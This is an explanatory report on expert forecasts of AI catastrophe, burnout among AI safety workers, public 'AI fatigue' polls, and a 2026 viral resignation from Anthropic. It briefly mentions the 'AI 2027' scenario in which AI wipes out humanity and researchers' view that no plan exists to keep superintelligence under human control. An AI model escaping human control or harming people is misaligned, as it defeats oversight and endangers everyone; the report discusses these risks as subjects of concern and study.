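Even members of the same group differ widely when they answer the same question. The summit attendees worked in the same field and answered a question with the same wording and deadline, but their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

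Some of this disagreement could be noise, since a person who answers 20% today might answer 35% next month. Researchers can check this with LEAP, which follows the same people over time. But the forecasters' written reasons suggest that much of the disagreement is real. LEAP's forecasters mostly agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but only some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules long before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

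Experts also disagree about whether current methods will lead to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold that view have less reason to fear an AI takeover soon.

Among the people most worried, though, differences over timing explain little of the disagreement about risk. The summit attendees also gave a date by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, with a median of 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Half of them gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and such a narrow spread makes any link harder to detect. The correlation would probably be stronger in a broader group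 that included people who expect AGI in 2100 or never.

Forecasts of AI progress can soon be checked against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

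In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction from AI, but they seem to have adjusted since. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's. By the ninth LEAP wave, they were also more likely than the experts to expect a major AI accident or attack, though that is a far milder outcome than extinction.

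A good record on software tasks is relevant to LEAP's larger estimates, though it doesn't qualify anyone to say whether AI will kill people on a vast scale. The experts made those estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. Their median probability of a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity this century is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. If they have been expecting slower progress than is occurring, by their own estimates they have also been putting too little weight on the more dangerous scenario.

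## Burnout and despair among people who work on the risk, 2022 to 2026

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced on the forum LessWrong that the institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals, and was hardly trying. He argued that survival was out of reach, so people working on the problem should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

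Because of the date, readers asked whether Yudkowsky meant it. According to a clarification that he and Nate Soares endorsed, only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. In a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

### What "dignity" meant

Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) if the chance of survival is *p*. On this scale, doubling the odds always earns one point. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% adds 17 percentage points and doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.1 percentage points, but it also roughly doubles the odds and so earns the same point. People who thought the cause was almost lost could still score points, and Yudkowsky hoped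 this would keep them working.

He also wanted to stop a kind of wishful thinking. A desperate researcher may reason that everyone is dead anyway unless some convenient assumption holds, and so plan as if it does. Anyone who makes three such independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

When he imagined a reader asking whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous." He also wrote that he had worked hardest when the odds seemed close to even, had knowingly burnt himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off.

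One reader wrote on LessWrong that the post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on coping. Ladish found the slogan "demotivating and depressing" because it made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He also said a leading researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Ladish said he didn't know how large this effect was across the field, and nobody measured it.

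His alternative came from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's but easier to live with. Commenters objected that card players know what is in their deck, while nobody knows what could still save humanity, and that someone who wrongly believes they have found the only way out might try something reckless. Ladish accepted that this concern was legitimate but worried more that people would stop trying to come up with plans.

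So many people posted their ways of coping that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected them in a guide, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and expanded it a year later. Much of the advice conflicts. One writer argues that a terrible forecast is no reason to feel terrible, while others consider grief a rational response. Another says that much of the online discussion is an addictive way to avoid painful feelings, and tells readers worn out by it to leave. Anna Salamon accepts that AI is an emergency, but doesn't think most people can help by exhausting themselves now.

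Scammell and DivineMango tell readers to try things and keep what works, since an approach that helps one person may harm another. That is sensible, but the guide collects personal strategies, so it is weak evidence of how many people needed them.

### A psychotherapist's account

The first description from a clinician came in August 2023. Ivanov (2023), in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, drew on his work as a psychotherapist with people in the field. He described six patterns, each through a character:

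- Alex works at a company that fights ageing. He expects AI to bring either doom or utopia, so his job seems pointless and he quits. He wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth.
- Bella can't bear not knowing how much time is left. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
- Chang has built his identity around AI safety, but lives far from anyone who shares his interest, and his family don't get it.
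- Dmitry, a student, thinks about nothing else and burns out without realising what has happened.
- Ezra feels less clever than everyone in the field. Every organisation he applies to turns him down, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay the bills.
- Francesca finds the arguments for extinction risk convincing, but so many eminent scientists dismiss them that she wonders if she is overreacting.

In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, Ivanov says that he altered the examples so that nobody could recognise a client.

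The title calls the problems "specific to AI safety". When a reader with no involvement in the field said they had all six, Ivanov replied that the problems were not unique to it but were far more common among his clients who worked in it. He gave no numbers, and his comparison covers only people who sought his help. The list is more useful as a description of the problems. Alex and Bella suffer because of what they believe about AI, and Dmitry overworks because of his beliefs. Ezra's trouble is mostly a crowded job market.

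### LeCun's charge

According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called those who warn of an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults" and said their prophecies leave many people feeling helpless. He wrote that fear can focus minds on finding a solution, but "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate."

In messages copied from the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, one person described months of grief and another reported trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years.

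LeCun claimed that predictions of doom distress people and make them passive. The messages support the first claim, at least for a few people, but they are poor evidence for the second, because people who join a campaign group are not passive. The frightening article in the experiment described earlier did not make its readers disengage either. LeCun also complained that a small number of well-funded "radicals" had major influence on regulators. He may be right that most frightened people do nothing while a few campaign, but the same is true of most causes, including those that don't frighten people.

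### Fatalism and persistence in 2025

By summer 2025, some leaders of the field were talking in ways that seemed to support LeCun's view. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong (2025) reported that Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, were not saving for retirement. Soares said "we've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thought the world was two years from something people could lose control over. Wong called the mood "a sort of fatalism".

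Not saving for retirement is an ambiguous sign of despair, since Chollet had also heard from people who had stopped saving because they expected AI to make everyone rich. Soares had not given up work, but had moved from research to raising awareness and was about to publish a book with Yudkowsky. He had no hope that technical safeguards would arrive in time, but still thought it worth warning people.

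Four months later the mood seemed different. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and officials in the Trump administration declared that the pessimists had been wrong. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (Lovely, 2025), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They remained committed to the cause. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said Ladish. They were frustrated mainly with politicians.

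The two articles are compatible. Two of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, had already told Wong in August that they now expected superintelligence later than the scenario had predicted. People can feel relieved about an extra year or two and still expect catastrophe. Neither article has much about ordinary staff. Journalists call the best-known people in a field, and those who have burnt out and left are rarely among them.

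### Greenberg's survey

The first survey to measure these problems came in 2026. Spencer Greenberg, a psychology researcher and entrepreneur who runs the website Clearer Thinking, presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. His team had surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. The number who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

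Respondents ticked the psychological challenges they faced from a list. The median number was six. These are the shares who chose each of the main ones:

- 68% difficulty switching off from work
- 60% imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough and of having got the job by mistake
- 59% burnout
- 56% guilt
- 54% anxiety or worry
- 32% loneliness or isolation
- 29% hopelessness or depression
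- 28% difficulties with other people
- 22% fear of death

About half (52%) said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg said very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a great deal without having either disorder.

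"Burnout" has a looser meaning here than in the World Health Organization's definition. Greenberg noted that people use the word for anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59% reported "some experience" of burnout, which could include a single bad month three years earlier.

Of the respondents, 59% reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness and apparently had some other problem. Trouble switching off was more than twice as common as hopelessness. These figures count against the view of some people in the field that burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork, and that this is why a few weeks off rarely cures it.

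### What the survey can't show

With so few respondents, the margin of error would be 9 to 13 points even for a random sample, and these respondents chose to take part. People who are struggling have more reason to answer questions about psychological challenges, which would push the figures up. But anyone who burnt out badly enough to quit is no longer in the field to be surveyed, and the most exhausted may not have had the energy to answer. That would push the figures down and might help explain why so few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

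The published figures also combine respondents who work on different causes. Suppose half worked on AI and half on everything else. An overall burnout rate of 59% would then be consistent with any rate from 18% to 100% among the AI half. The true rate is unlikely to be near either end, but the survey can't show that AI safety workers are worse off than people who campaign against factory farming, who also deal with distressing material.

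The survey also can't show whether despair has grown, even alongside Yudkowsky's post and the fatalism of 2025, because no one asked the same questions in 2022 that produced the 59%. And without a comparison group, it can't show whether the work causes the distress. If worriers are more likely to take up careers preventing disasters, a survey of those careers will find a lot of worry whatever the work is like. Greenberg described himself as a lifelong worrier. The personal account in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) is also consistent with this. Makataomu, who is trying to enter the field from a region with few AI safety contacts, had been prone to depressive feelings for many years.

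### The subject or the job?

In August 2026 the survey set off an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what causes burnout. One side pointed to the subject itself. Someone who believes their work affects whether humanity survives always has a reason to work another hour, and may struggle to justify an evening off. Therapists who treat people in the field told Rodriguez about clients in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency who compulsively check the news and feel unable to slow down. A programme manager in the field suggested that the moral stakes could explain why burnout was high even among people who did not work the longest hours.

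*Knowing too much alone*, a post on the same forum, compares this to the distress of climate scientists, which grows as the evidence accumulates and which few people around them know how to handle. Its author acknowledged reasoning by analogy and knew of no study of such distress among people working on AI safety.

The other side thought this explanation was partly true but also flattering, because people would rather believe they are worn out from confronting the end of the world than from a badly run job. On this view, AI safety jobs combine long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. Young academics work under similar conditions and report similar problems.

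Bene, who took part in the discussion, argued that if the cause of the distress is structural, one change to how the field hires and funds people could help everyone, while the cost of supporting individuals grows with every new worker. Bene also said that AI safety could learn from universities, which have studied their own mental health problem for longer. A critic replied that universities have known about the problem for decades and have not fixed it. The critic also argued that AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks academia's low pay and oversupply of PhDs, so similar rates of distress would suggest that something about the subject causes it.

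### How insecure is the work?

That reply depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and for newcomers they often are not. According to one 2025 estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time positions. The total may be a few thousand higher, because many people do such work elsewhere. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships and about 300 other fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months and some are part-time, so the figures for jobs and fellowships aren't directly comparable, but temporary places are clearly a large part of the field.

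MATS, one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. About three quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed up with one group of 18 people five months after their extension ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

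Eighteen people are too few to support a general claim, and a larger dataset is less bleak. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine later-stage fellowships, nearly four in five had done only one, though some would still call it a gig economy when 21.5% had done another. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety, but the figure doesn't separate those in stable jobs from those moving between grants.

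The comparison with academia is weakest on pay, since some AI safety fellowships pay well. Short contracts might be a worse problem for fellows than for academics. A postdoc is usually funded for a year or more at a time, while a fellow may have to apply for the next position after ten weeks.

Some strain comes from management rather than contracts. At a summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area, several participants complained of unclear expectations and poor follow-through from senior colleagues, who could be excellent in a crisis but careless in routine work. One resident burnt out quickly and went back to a more conventional career. The resident's colleagues, housemates and friends all worked on AI, and the subject came up at every meal, so workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout.

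### Are the academic figures comparable?

The commenter who compared the survey with academia had asked a chatbot to find the figures. They come from real studies, but few of them measure what Greenberg's team measured:

| Greenberg's survey | Figure from academia | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 68% have difficulty switching off | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 PhD students worldwide (*Nature*, 2019) |
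| 60% have imposter syndrome | 42% have frequent imposter thoughts | 302 Australian PhD students |
| 54% have anxiety or worry | 17% have clinically significant symptoms of anxiety | 15,626 PhD students in nine studies |
| 29% have hopelessness or depression | 24% have clinically significant symptoms of depression | PhD students in a review of several studies |
| 32% are lonely or isolated | 24% are severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin during the pandemic |
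| 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% have considered leaving over work-related mental health | 7,600 postdocs worldwide (*Nature*) |

The first row compares having a problem with ranking something as a concern. A student who sees friends every evening might still put work–life balance among her top five concerns, because she has to protect it. The last row is a closer comparison, but the postdocs were considering leaving because of their mental health, while Greenberg's 45% includes people who only thought about doing less.

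The rows on anxiety and depression differ in a more important way. The academic studies counted people whose symptoms passed a clinical threshold, while Greenberg's respondents only had to tick a box. The 29% and the 24% look alike, but they can't mean the same thing, because Greenberg also said that very few of his respondents appeared to have major depression. If "very few" means something like 5%, his respondents were doing much better than the PhD students on the only roughly comparable measure. This comparison is tentative, because he gave no figure on the podcast and the studies may have used different thresholds, but it makes the table hard to use as evidence that AI safety work is unusually harmful.

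The table doesn't establish that working conditions are to blame either, because two groups can report the same amount of distress for different reasons. It does show that high rates of imposter syndrome and overwork are normal among ambitious young people in competitive research jobs. The same rates among AI safety workers therefore don't need a special explanation, though the burden of the subject may still add to them.

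I expect heavy workloads and alarm at AI's progress both to matter, and each to make the other worse. In September, Lee (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relayed a *Financial Times* report that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave or had counselling for their mental health. Four people familiar with the institute mentioned both the intense testing before each new model's release and the alarming speed at which AI was improving and spreading. These pressures are hard to separate because faster progress also means more models to test.

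Researchers could better separate the effect of the subject from that of job insecurity by asking AI safety workers for their p(doom), contract type and symptoms. If the subject causes burnout, people with a high p(doom) should have more symptoms than people with a low p(doom) on the same type of contract. If job insecurity causes it, people on short contracts should have more symptoms whatever their p(doom). Including machine learning researchers with no interest in extinction risk would add the comparison group that Greenberg's survey lacked.

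### Support, and whether it works

Mental health support exists but is scattered. The Mental Health Navigator, a directory for the effective altruism community, lists about 80 providers. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free groups in which trained peers guide participants through cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In August 2026 it planned to prioritise AI safety workers in its next round, in November. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has invited proposals that could cover mental health projects. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* suggests that about $300,000 would pay for the services its author thinks are missing, including structured therapy before people reach a crisis.

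Ordinary therapy doesn't always help people who work on AI risk. In one common CBT exercise, a client examines the evidence for and against a worry and often finds it exaggerated. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for someone who has spent years studying the evidence on AI risk and still finds it alarming. Ivanov's Bella had the same trouble with her therapist. Greenberg prefers to ask what purpose constant alertness serves. Alertness prepares the body for immediate action, which doesn't help against a danger that may take years, and even Olympic athletes who care only about winning set aside time to rest.

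The main evidence that any of this works comes from Rethink Wellbeing. A staff member said that earlier groups, drawn from the wider effective altruism community, suggested a possible gain of four to eight hours of productive work a week, or a tenth to a fifth of a 40-hour week. That seems high next to the one available estimate of the total loss. In a rough calculation, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, estimated that the field loses 6% to 7% of its output to mental health problems, or about two and a half hours a week per person. Both figures could be right, because people who join a support group are probably worse off than average and have more to gain. But the first figure comes from the organisation that runs the groups, and the person who requested the second had only skimmed the calculation.

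Many people who could use help don't seem to ask for it. One coach with nearly five years' experience had received about a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community outside its conferences, and had formally coached fewer than half of those people. Rethink Wellbeing believes that some people don't know support exists. Others may not recognise that they need it. makataomu repeatedly mistook signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline, then put off writing about it for about six months, partly because advanced AI seemed so close.

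A proper test would offer places in a programme to a random half of applicants, then compare the two groups' burnout and working hours six months later. The other half could join the next round. Rethink Wellbeing would first have to find enough applicants, and it says reaching people is already its main difficulty.

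## AI fatigue in research, at work and among the public, 2025 and 2026

Many people who don't work on extinction risk also say AI wears them out. The causes and the quality of the evidence differ between researchers, office workers and the general public.

### Researchers and engineers

In *AI Fatigue*, an opinion essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, an AI practitioner describes forgetting a work password they had typed almost every day for a year. Getting back in took about an hour. The practitioner treats the lapse as a sign of overload after months of trying to keep up with new papers and models. Colleagues described the same exhaustion, though they were also excited to be in the field.

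The essay defines AI fatigue as "collective exhaustion" caused by the pace of AI, and much of the essay is about volume. In December 2024, researchers posted more than 6,000 AI papers on arXiv. The essay estimates that someone reading four hours a day would get through 8% of them. That is about 480 papers in a month at 15 minutes each, which is closer to skimming than reading. Nobody needs to read every AI paper, so the figure helps explain why people feel behind but is weaker evidence that they are.

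The author borrows the idea of "surge capacity", the mental and physical reserves that people draw on in a disaster. These reserves suit emergencies that end, but AI had been moving at this speed for more than two years with no clear end. The author briefly mentions the moral weight of building a technology that could transform society, but doesn't bring up extinction.

Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games at New York University, describes his own weariness in the essay "AI Allergy". Both essays are personal accounts, and conversations with colleagues can't show how common a feeling is. Forgetting passwords can also have other causes, such as poor sleep.

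Other engineers complain about the tools more than the pace of research. Talker Research, a polling company, quotes the software engineer Siddhant Khare, who was consumed by reviewing code that AI had written. Writing code himself used to give him a break between hard decisions. Francesco Bonacci, who founded the company Cua AI, said he ended up with many half-finished projects because AI made it so easy to start another.

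Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, describes a more systematic study, in which a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a US technology firm of 200 people for eight months. They found that AI tools increased employees' workloads, which led to more burnout, and that the line between work and free time blurred. This is better evidence than an essay, but it comes from one firm, and most people at a technology firm are not AI researchers. There is good reason to believe that some researchers and engineers are worn out, but much less evidence of how many.

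### Workers and "brain fry"

The best-known figures on AI and tiredness at work come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article based on a survey of 1,488 full-time US employees of large companies. The study came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, and the University of California, Riverside.

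Bedard and colleagues defined brain fry as mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond a person's cognitive capacity. In their survey, 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced this at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog and headaches. One finance director went back and forth with AI for so long that they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

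Because the question included the word "ever", a single episode was enough for a yes. By that standard, 14% is low, since most AI users apparently couldn't recall one. But respondents also had to identify the cause of their fatigue. An accountant with a headache after ten hours at a screen might blame the AI, the screen or the deadline, so the figure could be too high or too low.

Checking AI's work was the most tiring way to use it. Workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading through a chatbot's text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity when they used four or more. Fatigue was higher among people who felt pressure from their teams to use AI, or who thought their employer would expect more work because of it. It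 was lower where employers valued work–life balance, and training from managers was associated with less brain fry.

People with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of other AI users. If all 1,488 respondents used AI, about 208 had brain fry, and the nine-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points in a random sample. The gap is probably real, but AI may not be the cause. Bad management can also leave staff with too many tools, too many mistakes to fix and a strong wish to leave. BCG has an interest in the diagnosis because its researchers recommend redesigning jobs around AI, and consultants sell that kind of project.

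HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports that brain fry was most common in marketing (25.9%) and human resources (19.3%), and least common in legal and compliance (5.6%). The rates in engineering and software development (17.8%) and information technology (16.0%) were slightly above average. If about 150 engineers answered, the margin of error for them would be around 6 points, so their true rate may be no higher than average.

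Brain fry is also different from burnout, and AI could increase brain fry while reducing burnout. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (2026), a column by an epidemiologist and dean, notes that in the same BCG study, people who used AI to get rid of tedious tasks often reported less burnout.

This fatigue is unrelated to fear of extinction. A marketing manager can exhaust herself comparing six versions of a slogan and still think that AI is perfectly safe. The 14% is decent evidence of overload from AI tools, but it should be discussed separately from burnout among AI safety workers, some of whom are distressed by what they believe about the future.

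Avoiding AI at work is not clear evidence of fatigue either. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Some may have been tired of the tools, but others may have distrusted them, feared for their jobs or found it quicker to work without them.

### What the public says it feels

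When YouGov asked Americans in spring 2026 how they felt about advances in AI, it let them tick as many of ten feelings as they liked. These are the results, with the wary or negative feelings on the left:

| Wary or negative | Share | Positive or neutral | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54% | Curious | 31% |
| Concerned | 47% | Hopeful | 23% |
| Skeptical | 38% | Impressed | 21% |
| Scared | 23% | Excited | 16% |
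| Overwhelmed | 14% | Indifferent | 11% |

"Overwhelmed" is the closest of these to exhaustion, and "indifferent" is the closest to boredom. At most 25% of people ticked either one. But the list did not include "tired", "bored" or "fed up", so someone who was sick of AI may have chosen "skeptical" instead. The poll is good evidence that wariness of AI is common, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are tired of the subject.

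Other polls asked more directly whether people have had too much of AI. In the October 2025 survey for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) found that 59% of adults thought they saw AI-made content online "too often", 15% thought they saw about the right amount, 2% didn't see enough and 24% weren't sure. Only 55% said they saw such content every day or frequently, so at least 4% of the sample saw it less often than that and still thought it was too much. Those people probably dislike or distrust the content rather than being tired of repetition. Distrust would be understandable, since 56% of the sample had mistaken something made by AI for the real thing.

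The poll that comes closest to measuring public fatigue is Talker Research's online survey of 2,000 adults from 5 to 8 March 2026. Of those surveyed, 54% were "getting tired of hearing" about AI and 46% thought AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, though the two groups may overlap. Talker Research paid for the poll itself and gives its stories to news outlets for free, so it has a reason to look for catchy results.

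Respondents to Talker Research's poll also seem unusually favorable toward AI, with 40% seeing it positively and 30% negatively. In the same week, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found that 16% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely positive, while 47% expected them to be mostly or entirely negative. Different questions could account for much of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on the 54%.

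### Avoiding the news

People who are tired of AI stories might start skipping them, but the best data on this kind of behaviour cover news in general. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets. Asked "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?", 42% said they did so sometimes or often, the same as a year earlier but up from 29% in 2017.

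Heavy coverage of one subject may drive people away from the news. News avoidance rose by 9 points in Norway, where journalists had covered the Greenland crisis and two royal scandals at length, and the Reuters Institute suggests that this was too much for some of the audience. Something similar could happen with AI, but the institute did not include AI when it asked people to judge the coverage of six big stories, among them climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine.

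A general decline in news interest makes any future figure on AI fatigue harder to interpret. Across 46 markets, the share of people who were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to 46% in 2026. If fewer people read about AI next year, they may be reading less news of every kind. To establish fatigue with AI in particular, a pollster would have to show that people were giving up AI stories faster than stories on other subjects, such as the economy.

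### Is the public tired of warnings?

None of these polls asked whether Americans are tired of being told that AI could kill them. YouGov's list was about advances in AI, and the Yahoo question was about AI-generated content. People who told Talker Research that they were tired of hearing about AI may have meant adverts, product launches or other people's talk about chatbots.

The claim can also mean either that people are annoyed or bored by the warnings, or that the warnings no longer worry them. A bus driver who switches off the radio whenever an expert starts talking about the end of the world could be doing so because he already agrees and has heard enough. He would be tired of hearing the warnings but still worried by them.

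To find out whether warning fatigue exists, a survey would have to ask the same people several times:

- how often they come across warnings that AI could cause human extinction
- whether that is too often, about right or not often enough, with separate questions about AI products, AI-made content and other AI news
- whether they have started to skip such warnings, and whether this is because they are bored, feel hopeless, don't believe them or have no time
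- how likely they think extinction is, and how much it worries them

A study of AI fatigue would also need to include the same questions about another danger, such as climate change, to separate fatigue with AI warnings from fatigue with bad news. As with Downs's cycle, a loss of interest would count as fatigue only if people still thought the danger was real. The loss of interest should also be greatest among those who had heard the most warnings.

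Indirect evidence suggests that the public has not gone numb. Concern about extinction had recovered by spring 2026, after three years of warnings. In October, Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view, about the same share as YouGov had found in June. Neither result rules out boredom, because people who are tired of the subject could still say that AI is moving too fast.

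Most people may not have heard enough warnings to be tired of them. Only 7.2% of the news articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024 mentioned existential risk. Someone who follows AI closely on social media may see a prediction of doom every day and assume that everyone else does too. Warning fatigue may well exist among people who follow the subject closely, but it is unproven among the general public.

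### Why use and dislike can rise together

AI use keeps growing, although fatigue might be expected to reduce it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in a year, while 76% still trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

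This may be partly because the users and the critics are different people. In the *Economist* poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all respondents. But many users didn't expect a benefit either. In Pew's survey, 49% used chatbots and only 16% expected AI to benefit society. Even if everyone in that 16% used a chatbot, at least two thirds of chatbot users expected something other than a benefit, though some of them will have expected a mixture of good and bad or been unsure.

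A better explanation is that people judge their own use of AI separately from its effect on society. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them helpful, and 15% felt mostly negative about the experience. A student can be grateful for help with her essay and still hate the fake videos in her feed. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, but according to the Reuters Institute they are also keener than older people on getting news from chatbots.

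Some AI use is involuntary. Axios reports that more employers are requiring workers to use AI and that some count its use in performance reviews. Talker Research found that 29% of people mostly saw AI being pushed on them by social media or work. An employee whose manager requires her to use a chatbot every day counts toward usage figures, but she may come to dislike it more as a result.

An *MIT Technology Review* article, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), similarly argues that people resent AI itself less than companies' efforts to push it into every part of life. This fits the Yahoo results, but the surveys the article cites mostly measure how people feel about AI, not whom they blame. A poll could test the idea with separate questions about AI tools people chose and AI features a company added without asking.

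Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future. This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because wealthy countries also have more office jobs that AI might replace, and people there may be gloomier about the future for reasons unrelated to AI. Within the United States, the *Economist* poll found the most pessimism among people who had never used AI.

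## September to December 2026: a viral resignation and a new round of polls

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher previously at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two days later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post had over 100 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the figure at over 110 million the same week.

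Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

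Hubinger's estimate is high compared with most expert forecasts. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to a worse outcome in less than half the time. His estimate is closer to those of the best-known people who worry about AI. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

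Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development and planned to brief other senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Amodei then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

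### Why this post spread

Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg counts at least four comparable departures or mass statements since 2023. The closest was Mrinank Sharma's resignation from the safeguards team at the same company, Anthropic, in February 2026. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and his post drew roughly a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views.

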